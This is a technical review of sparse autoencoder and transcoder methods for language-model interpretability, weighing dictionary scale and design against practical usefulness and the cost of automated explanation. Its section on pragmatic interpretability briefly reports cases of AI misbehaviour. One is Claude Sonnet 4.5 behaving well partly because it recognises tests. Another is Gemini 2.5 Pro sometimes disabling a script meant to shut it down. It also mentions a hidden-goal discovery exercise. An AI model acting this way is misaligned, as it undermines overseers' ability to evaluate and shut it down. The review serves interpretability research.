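TopK drops a value of 3 on token A while keeping a value of 0.5 on token B. BatchTopK keeps the 3 and drops the 0.5, which usually gives a lower total error. With BatchTopK, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. It had lower error than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B at the same average sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret. The design is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes experiments that use BatchTopK for every SAE.

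### JumpReLU and its gradient

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold θ. JumpReLU leaves an encoder value unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero otherwise. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

so an active latent costs the same whether its activation is large or small, and nothing pushes the activation down.

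The thresholds have the same problem as the gate in a Gated SAE. On a single token, raising θ from 1.00 to 1.01 changes nothing unless the encoder value lies between the two. Across many tokens, though, a few values do lie in that gap, and the latent turns off on those tokens. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with θ, at the rate

(I − λ) × p

where p measures how densely encoder values are packed around θ, and I is the average increase in squared error when the latent turns off on a borderline token. If I is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the rate is negative, so raising the threshold lowers the loss. On borderline tokens, the latent wasn't worth its cost. If I is 0.8, training lowers the threshold instead.

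To estimate this rate, they use a straight-through estimator, which applies one rule when computing the output and another when computing gradients. They compute the output with the real jump, but compute the gradient as if the jump were a steep ramp inside a narrow window around θ, so only tokens in that window affect the threshold. If the window is too narrow, it contains very few tokens and the estimate is noisy. If it is too wide, it includes tokens that are not close to the threshold. They used a width of 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean square of 1.

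JumpReLU avoids both the extra reconstruction of a Gated SAE and the partial sorting that TopK needs. But in its original form, researchers can't choose the number of active latents directly and have to try several values of λ. A variant addresses this by penalising the difference between the actual number and a target. McDougall and colleagues used a version of that penalty for *Gemma Scope 2*. They also penalised latents that fire very often, and report that this can eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

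The differences among the newer designs are small. In tests on Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU gave consistently better reconstructions than Gated SAEs and equal or slightly better ones than TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a "mild improvement". Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better except at the sparsest setting. Each team found its own design competitive with or better than the alternatives, and each tested only one or two models. Most of the benefit seems to have come from abandoning the original L1 design.

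### Converting a better method into extra width

One way to compare method with scale is to estimate how wide a dictionary trained with the old method would have to be to match the new method's error. We can call this the new method's equivalent width. Error falls slowly as width grows, so even a small improvement in method can have a large equivalent width.

OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 predicts a normalised error of 0.277 with 1 million latents and k = 128, of which 0.177 is the floor. If a new method reduced the total error by 10%, to 0.249, without changing the floor, the reducible part would fall from 0.100 to about 0.073. With the width exponent of 0.22, the old method would need (0.100/0.073)^(1/0.22), or about 4.3, times as many latents to match it. Training those latents to convergence would take about 11 times as much compute. If the new method also lowered the floor, it could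 eventually reach an error that the old method couldn't match at any width.

The advantage of a better method may also grow with scale. With 128 active latents, Gao and colleagues found that error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU. They give a formula only for TopK, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two designs have equal errors at 32,768 latents and the same error floor, with exponents of 0.22 for TopK and 0.18 for ReLU. A TopK dictionary would then match a ReLU dictionary 2.2 times as wide at 1 million latents, and one 4 times as wide at 16 million.

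This example also weakens the contrast between improving the method and increasing the width. With a steeper curve, each additional latent reduces the error by more, so a laboratory with a better method has more reason to train a wide dictionary. The argument for method first is therefore strongest as advice to improve the method before increasing the width, because added width is more useful with a better method.

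Equivalent width measures only error. If a new method gives clearer latents but slightly worse reconstructions, the calculation counts it as a loss.

### Training on the model's predictions

Reconstruction error weights mistakes in all directions equally, but some mistakes change the subject model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and penalising any change in the predictions, usually measured as the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities.

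*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calculates that training six SAEs end-to-end on a model's middle layer can multiply the compute for activations by up to 48. Running the model with and without the reconstruction, and then computing gradients, takes about four times as much compute as collecting activations once. The model must also run to its last layer instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the compute. The six SAEs can no longer share activations, which multiplies it by up to six.

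Karvonen instead trains an SAE on reconstruction error as usual and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. The loss is

½ × (squared error + α × KL)

where α is recalculated for each batch so that both terms have the same size. This keeps the total at its previous scale, so settings chosen for the first stage still work.

The short second stage reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not fully converged. McDougall and colleagues used this approach for a few of the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs.

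Such a large gain for so little compute is good evidence that the training objective matters, but we may learn little from it about the latents. Karvonen found that a very small correction to the SAE's weights, a rank-2 adapter, gave more than half of the benefit. Several different corrections gave similar benefits, but these were not additive when he combined them. He suggests that ordinary training leaves one common error that is easy to remove. If so, most of the improvement comes from fixing that error, and the dictionary may contain much the same concepts as before. In his tests of the latents themselves, some scores rose and others fell.

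### Transcoders instead of autoencoders

Researchers can also change what the dictionary reconstructs. An SAE reconstructs activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe a step of the computation. McDougall and colleagues explain why this helps researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another is linear, so they can calculate it without analyzing the MLP block in between.

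Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that transcoder latents had higher average interpretability scores than SAE latents. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed their targets less well. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) recounts, they removed this disadvantage with a skip connection, at no cost to the scores. A skip transcoder predicts

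ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

where f is the list of latent activations and W_skip is a learned matrix applied directly to the input. The matrix handles any part of the MLP block's behaviour that is linear, so the latents only have to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues also found that skip connections lowered the error at a given sparsity in Gemma 3.

Transcoders and SAEs have different targets, so a lower error for one does not mean that it explains more of the model. A skip connection also lowers a transcoder's error partly by moving some of the computation into a dense matrix that nobody has split into interpretable parts. For tracing computations, though, choosing a transcoder may be worth more than making an SAE wider, because an SAE of any width does not model what the next MLP block does with its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes circuit research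 on Qwen-3 models that used transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer, about 1/200 as many as in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

### Lower error without clearer latents

The main evidence against this view is that better designs have not made individual latents noticeably easier for people to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to judge latents from 81 Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Each person saw one latent from every SAE, in random order, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it had a single main meaning. The 405 ratings were similar for all three designs.

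That leaves 135 ratings per design, which is too few to detect a small difference. If about half the answers were "yes", the difference between two designs would be uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way. The team also ran a larger test of automated interpretation, in which Gemini Flash explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predicted their activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on average, but scores varied much more between latents of the same design.

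In an earlier blinded comparison of 342 latents, scored 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes", Gated SAEs averaged 0.13 points higher than the original design. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable.

Supporters of better methods can reply that these methods help even when their latents are rated no clearer. If a Gated SAE needs half as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well, a person has half as many to read on each token, which makes the description easier to use. But the ratings did not test whether the latents correspond to what the model computes, and the benefit is limited if they do not.

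Some of the people who developed these designs have since turned to other problems. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. Five of the six *Gemma Scope 2* authors had worked on both Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Their change of priorities suggests that people with long experience of this work expect the next activation function to bring smaller gains than the last few did. But this is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they continued to refine their own training recipe.

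### Better recipes at a fixed budget

Some research keeps the architecture and budget fixed and changes other parts of training. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) argue that changes to architecture alone cannot solve feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent already covers. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on some short words because another latent fires on them instead.

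One proposed remedy for feature absorption is to replace 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis before the subject model reads it. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE has fewer chances to merge their features. The remedy was tested on Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They had 4,096 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens, with and without masking. With 20 active latents, masking raised the score for avoiding absorption from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, masking lowered the score slightly with 80 or 160 active latents.

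At the sparsest setting on Pythia, masking also reduced the variance the SAE explained, from 72.2% to 71.3%. Masking would therefore look worse in a comparison based on equivalent width, even though the dictionary had less absorption. The experiment is small, but it shows that a method can improve the latents without improving the reconstruction error.

In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) change the scale of the SAE's inputs. The last step of a language model multiplies its activations by a matrix to produce output scores, which can stretch some directions much more than others. If one direction is stretched 100 times as much as another, an error in the activations along that direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the other. An SAE trained on those scores therefore concentrates on the more stretched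 direction.

They tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features, and scored how closely the learned directions matched them, with 1 being a perfect match. Undoing the stretching raised the score from 0.506 to 0.913 with the same training budget. In a separate test, they created the features in the stretched space, and undoing the stretching lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. A better method can therefore improve results substantially without more compute, but only if its assumptions fit the data, and nobody knows the true features of a real language model in advance.

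Xiao and Wilson also found that longer training can narrow the gap between methods. In one set of tests on small classification outputs, it reduced the gap in reconstruction from 0.0198 to 0.0016. Some improved methods may therefore just train faster, a benefit a laboratory could also get by using more compute. The comparison of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B is less open to this objection, because all of them had converged after 8 billion tokens.

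## The case that dictionary compute buys little understanding

Sceptics doubt that researchers learn much more about the subject model from wider dictionaries and better training methods, though they accept that both lower reconstruction error. Their best-known evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released hundreds of open dictionaries. In March 2025 the team reported that simple probes had outperformed its SAEs on a practical task, and it lowered the priority of its SAE research.

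### Perfect reconstruction without understanding

One sceptical argument is purely logical. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an infinitely wide SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly with one active latent. Such a dictionary would fit any model equally well, so it would reveal nothing about the model being studied. They add that, at infinite width, a TopK SAE set up their way would be optimal before any training.

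This limit is very far away, as a rough calculation shows. A latent at an angle θ to an activation leaves a fraction sin²θ of the activation's squared length unexplained. Keeping that fraction below 1% requires a latent within about 5.7 degrees of every activation. In two dimensions, 32 evenly spaced latents are enough. If activations could point anywhere in d dimensions, the number needed would grow roughly as 10^d, and d is in the thousands for a large language model.

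No laboratory will train such a dictionary. Real SAEs explain most of the variance with millions of latents or fewer, which would be impossible if the activations had no structure. The argument shows only that error can fall to zero without any gain in understanding, so we need some other measurement to tell whether a lower error reflects better understanding. Something similar can happen at ordinary widths. In the synthetic tests of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

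Averaging interpretability scores over all latents can also be misleading. Suppose that in a dictionary of a million latents, 4,000 fire on every token, do all the reconstruction and are uninterpretable, while each of the others responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens. Then 99.6% of the latents are easy to explain, but almost everything active on a given token is unintelligible. Google DeepMind's team used an example like this to argue for weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. A dictionary with 4,000 latents active on every token would not be sparse, but the team did find latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that fired on many tokens and often seemed uninterpretable.

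### Harmful intent and the plain linear probe

In the March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if it contained a successful jailbreak, wording designed to get round a model's refusals.

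They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe uses the whole activation vector, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few interpretable latents should pick up fewer of them.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless requests that sound toxic. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The jailbreaks and innocuous instructions differed between the two sets.

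The table shows the AUROC of linear probes on the model's activations, and how much performance dropped when the probes were applied to an SAE's reconstruction of those activations instead. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data | Linear probe on activations | Drop with the original SAE | Drop with the SAE finetuned on chats |
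|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions kept nearly everything the probe needed on familiar prompts, but not on unfamiliar ones. If the drops are in AUROC, like the other scores, the probe ranked about 49 in 1,000 pairs wrongly with the original SAE's reconstructions, compared with about 1 in 1,000 with the activations.

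Probes on the latents themselves also did worse. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, and with about 20 they could fit the training set, but they still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probes more robust too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

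Smith and colleagues changed their priorities partly because of this task and partly because other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simple alternatives. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them, but did not call them useless.

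Their advice on compute was nearly the opposite of the case for larger dictionaries. They asked whether someone could train acceptable SAEs with much less compute, even if quality fell somewhat. They also wanted researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between error and sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

### What a larger dictionary could have changed

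Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the SAE probes' poor performance and suspected that several were true. The explanations would have different consequences for a laboratory considering a wider dictionary.

| Possible explanation | Would more width help? |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses | No, even if the dictionary were perfect |
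| It is, but the SAE learned those concepts badly | Only if the dictionary was too narrow to learn them well |
| The dictionary lacks some of the necessary concepts | Probably |
| The dictionary represents misleading clues as well as real ones | No, and it might add more misleading clues |

The finetuning results suggest that training data was part of the problem. The original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as chats, without replies from the chat model. Finetuning them on real chats closed about half the gap between the best single latent and the linear probe, with no change in dictionary width. However, adding the harmful and harmless prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn new concepts. This is evidence against the explanation that the training data merely lacked the relevant text. Smith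 and colleagues drew no conclusion about width, and their results don't rule out that a much larger dictionary would narrow the gap.

Even so, the larger dictionary could have beaten the linear probe by at most 0.001, because the probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues would have taken a close second place as a good sign, but for this task a laboratory would have no reason to pay for a large dictionary when a probe that needs little compute was almost perfect.

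Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, which defends SAEs for other uses, that a reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation does. With unlimited labelled examples and no restriction on the probe's form, a probe on the reconstruction could therefore never beat one on the activation, however wide the SAE is.

The rule is less strict for ordinary linear probes. Each latent has a threshold, so a linear probe on latents can separate some cases that a linear probe on activations can't. Discarding irrelevant information may also help when there are few labelled examples. A better dictionary could therefore outperform raw activations on some detection tasks, but where labels are plentiful and a linear probe works well, a wider dictionary can do little more than recover information that the activations already contain.

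Sam Marks, who had worked on an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden goal, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that it tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. That hypothesis might be false however good the dictionary is, so in his view even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. Smith and colleagues conceded that they had become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better.

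Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept of harm, slightly different from the one in the labels. An SAE that found the model's version would score worse on the labels but explain the model better. The commenter proposed testing whether latents can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of understanding, but doing well on it would not make SAEs better at detecting the harm that the labels describe, which is what someone monitoring users' requests would want to detect.

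### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

By December 2025 the team had extended its doubts about SAEs to much of the field. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead", according to a summary by Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

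In place of that ambition, the team proposes to measure progress with proxy tasks, which have measurable results today and stand in for goals that researchers can't yet test directly. For example, developers will want to know whether a future model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. One proxy task for this is to suppress that recognition in a current model.

Reconstruction error does not meet this standard. Google DeepMind says its researchers lowered the reconstruction error of SAEs during 2024 without knowing how low it needed to be, or what a lower error implied about what SAEs could do. It says they learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful intent.

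The main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's standard alignment tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for starting with simple methods. This is one case, but the researchers got a useful result with almost no compute beyond running the model.

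In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. In such cases, choosing a good question matters more than having a larger dictionary, so interpretability does not look compute-bound. However, the team started with the written reasoning partly because methods that use internal activations were expensive on a model that large. Google DeepMind also writes that anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders should treat them as a standard tool. Compute spent in advance can therefore change which method is simplest.

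Google DeepMind also suggests a reason to expect diminishing returns. It thinks that a model's behaviour depends on some prominent structure that people can understand and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It attributes the successes of interpretability to the prominent part, and sees little progress on the rest. If this is right, the first compute used on dictionaries would reveal the easiest and most useful structure, and further compute would mostly reveal minor details. This view is a general impression rather than a measured trend in the value of latents. The team accepts that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, but doubts that these concepts have helped enough with practical tasks to justify the investment.

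*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the standard of judging interpretability against methods that never look inside the model will favour whatever improves the score over whatever produces understanding. Another critic noted that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and its proxy tasks can measure understanding. In one, researchers try to discover a goal that others have secretly trained into a model. If a larger dictionary helped them succeed more often, that would count in favour of scaling under this standard.

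### A new release after the change of priorities

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after setting out this position, the team released *Gemma Scope 2*. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team had given lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs but still hoped other people would find the dictionaries useful.

McDougall and colleagues give a more specific reason, which is that many researchers had recently used SAEs to study how models work internally and to trace behaviour that takes several steps, and the quality of the research based on the first Gemma Scope had encouraged the team. Researchers can doubt that another year of work on SAE design would bring large gains and still think existing designs are useful. A public release also means that outside groups don't each have to train their own dictionaries.

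McDougall and colleagues present the collection as a way to accelerate safety research, and they mostly have exploratory uses in mind. So the release does not show that the team had changed its mind about how useful SAEs are for detection.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

The main reply to the sceptics is that they tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Detection and steering act on known concepts, since the researcher names the concept at the start and can collect examples of it. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find out which concept is relevant, and it may be an ordinary one such as surprise.

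One of their examples is a method for finding out what makes people click on news headlines:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text.
2. Select the latents that predict how many people engaged with each headline.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

In the study they cite, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. The method can also work with unreliable latents, because once a researcher has a hypothesis, someone can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE. When a latent is used for detection, each of its failures is an error in the result.

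In another example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended with "rabbit". Researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments supported the idea. Researchers using probes probably would not have thought to train one for rabbits at that point in the text.

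These examples differ in how strongly they support SAEs as a way to understand models. The study of headlines is about texts and readers, and uses a model only for its embeddings. The poetry result is about a model, but it came from cross-layer transcoders rather than SAEs. Google DeepMind also describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, so the remaining disagreement is about how much discovery is worth. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts would not be persuaded to invest more in SAEs.

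Marks describes a use that fits neither category. Suppose a classifier of short biographies has learned to rely on gender, and the available data doesn't separate gender from occupation. The researcher knows which concept to remove but can't train a probe for it. With a dictionary, the researcher can find the latents for gender and switch them off. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in problems like this, and only about 35% in unexpected discoveries. But deleting gendered words also worked well in the biography experiment, and another commenter doubted that researchers would often be unable to create the data they needed.

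### How much width discovery needs

The case for wider dictionaries is stronger for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. A researcher can train a probe for a known concept that the dictionary lacks, but may never notice that an unknown one is missing. Latents also need to be specific. Peng and colleagues point out that if the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning its rhyme. Anthropic's results on rare concepts suggest that a wider dictionary is more likely to have a latent that is specific enough.

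The value of the extra latents depends on what the researcher is studying. In a set of 10,000 headlines, a concept that appears in 1% of them gives 100 examples, enough to look for an effect on readers, while a concept that appears in one headline in 10,000 gives about one example, too few to learn much from. A wider dictionary would add many latents for concepts this rare, but the dataset would be too small to make much use of them. When a researcher is investigating a single strange response from a model, however, one rare latent could explain it. Extra compute is therefore easier to justify for studying models than for analysing collections of text.

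Other methods can also be used for discovery. In the exercise to uncover a model's hidden goal, Marks and his colleagues found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Peng and colleagues don't report the width or training compute of the dictionaries behind their examples, so those successes don't show whether a dictionary's size affects how many discoveries it leads to.

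Google DeepMind's advice on using *Gemma Scope 2* is the closest thing to practical guidance. For finding latents connected to a model's behaviour, it suggests that dictionaries of about 262,000 latents should suit most users, although it also released versions with about a million. For tracing computations through many layers, it says that wider dictionaries allow a richer analysis but can require so many computing resources that 16,000 latents may be the better choice.

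## The case for spending the compute on automated explanation

People can label only a tiny share of the latents in a large dictionary. At five minutes per latent, one person would need about 640 years of full-time work to label 16 million. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the main bottleneck has shifted from learning latents to discovering the interesting ones among them. On this view, a laboratory that has trained a dictionary should spend extra compute on having language models explain its latents. It could also skip the dictionary and train a model to describe activations directly.

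### From activations to tested explanations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline that they tested on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It works as follows:

1. Run the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent fires.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, mark the active tokens and list their activation values.
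3. Have a language model, the explainer, write a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give a language model, the scorer, the description and a new set of passages, and check how well it can pick out the ones that activate the latent.

The explanation depends on which passages the explainer reads in the second step. One latent fires on "buffer" in several senses, and also on "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer read only the passages with the strongest activations, it described buffers as things that separate or protect, and the scorer identified 74% of test passages correctly. When it read passages from the whole range of activations, it included the other words, and accuracy rose to 93%. For a latent about food and leftovers, the explainer missed the pattern in the wider sample and wrote vaguely about prepositions and articles. Accuracy fell from 89% to 54%, close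 to guessing.

The older way to score an explanation is simulation, in which the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced five other tests. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage. Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation helps a language model predict the passage. Intervention scoring changes the latent's activation and checks whether the explanation matches the effect on the subject model's output.

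For a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for a random explanation. The two scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", for example, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it describes the active tokens well but is too vague about the passages in which they appear. Of the five tests that were compared with human ratings, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69. High scores don't guarantee that a latent reflects something the model learned, since Lamsiyah and colleagues report that latents from models with random weights sometimes score about as well.

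### Tests that a broad explanation can pass

An explanation needs good precision, and it also needs good recall, meaning it covers most of the text on which the latent fires. EleutherAI, the research group where most of the pipeline's developers worked, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision.

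Suppose "stop" appears in one passage in 1,000 and the latent fires on one in 10,000. The broad explanation, that the latent fires on "stop", is then right only one time in ten when it predicts firing. But if a test uses 100 random passages on which the latent is silent, there is a better than 90% chance that none contains "stop" and the explanation gets a perfect score. Finding one mistake would take about 1,100 random passages on average, and a reasonable estimate of precision might take 10,000.

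The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific. An approach that takes less compute is to look for hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent, for example by taking passages that activate a similar latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on ordinary unseen passages as moderate evidence for a description and require hard negatives for stronger evidence. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of explanations can't be used to distinguish similar latents.

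Marcílio-Jr and Eler had GPT-5 mini explain 36,864 latents from a small model, SmolLM2. Several of the published explanations describe arrows, bullets and other menu and list symbols in almost interchangeable terms. The latents may be near-duplicates, or the explanations may omit what distinguishes them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by replacing free text with a structured language for describing latents. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, and more concise and consistent.

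### What 16 million explanations would cost

The table estimates the cost of explaining a dictionary as wide as OpenAI's largest. The estimate assumes 2,000 tokens to write each explanation (1,280 for the 40 passages and about 720 for the instructions, activation values and answer) and 100 test passages per latent. The token counts and costs for the tests are Paulo and colleagues' published figures, scaled up to 16 million latents.

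| Step | Tokens per latent | Tokens for 16 million latents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | 2,000 | 32 billion | $11,000 |
| Embedding test | 4,000 | 64 billion | $8,000 |
| Detection test | 17,200 | 276 billion | $94,000 |
| Fuzzing test | 19,800 | 318 billion | $108,000 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 1.7 trillion | $576,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 543,600 | 8.7 trillion | $3 million |

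These costs are for Llama 3.1 70B at about $0.34 per million tokens, except for the embedding test, which uses a much smaller model. That price was published more than a year ago, so the token counts are a more lasting guide than the dollar figures. Writing every explanation and running both detection and fuzzing would take 626 billion tokens and cost about $213,000. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would cost close to $2 million at the prices in the same study.

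A large laboratory could easily afford automated explanation, partly because testing explanations has become much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that it could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. A serious test of precision would still be expensive. Detection with 10,000 random passages per latent, instead of 100, would need about 28 trillion tokens and cost $9.4 million.

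The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the passages. On 10 million tokens, 15% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents never fired, although this fell to 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. If 128 of 16 million latents are active on each token, the average latent fires 80 times in 10 million tokens. That is fewer than the 140 passages needed, 40 to write the explanation and 100 to test it, so a wider dictionary also needs more text.

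Using more compute on each explanation brought little improvement. The median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer, 0.74 with the 70B version, 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 with a human. Showing the explainer 60 passages instead of 40 or having it reason step by step didn't help. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama rather than Claude, and newer models might do better. But these results suggest that one-shot explanation needs compute mainly to cover more latents, and that extra compute per latent soon stops helping.

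Some latents are also hard to explain from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that descriptions of activating text can't specify what a latent changes in the model's computation. They instead multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the model's output scores, which gives the tokens the latent promotes. This requires no text or calls to a language model. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models had a coherent group of such tokens. For those latents, the multiplication can replace some of an explainer's work, but the others need a different method.

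### Explainers that run their own tests

An explainer that can run experiments can find its mistakes without relying on random text. For the "stop" latent, it could write "Please stop the car", run the sentence through the subject model, and find that the latent doesn't activate. That one sentence would be as informative as about 1,100 random passages.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system of this kind, with two connected loops. In the first, an agent proposes competing explanations of a latent, writes prompts to distinguish between them, and revises the explanations based on the results. In the second, an agent writes sets of prompts about a topic, groups the resulting activations by similarity, and uses the groups to find candidate latents. On Gemma 2 models, the agents' explanations were better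 than one-shot explanations. The system also found latents specific to particular languages and others relevant to safety.

The improvement over one-shot explanation comes from both a better procedure and more compute, so we can't infer from it how much a larger token budget would improve the explanations. If an agent used 100,000 tokens on each latent, an invented but plausible figure, explaining 16 million latents would take 1.6 trillion tokens and cost about $544,000 at the Llama price above. EleutherAI suggests surveying a dictionary with cheap methods and using agents only for latents where those methods disagree.

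### Answering questions about activations

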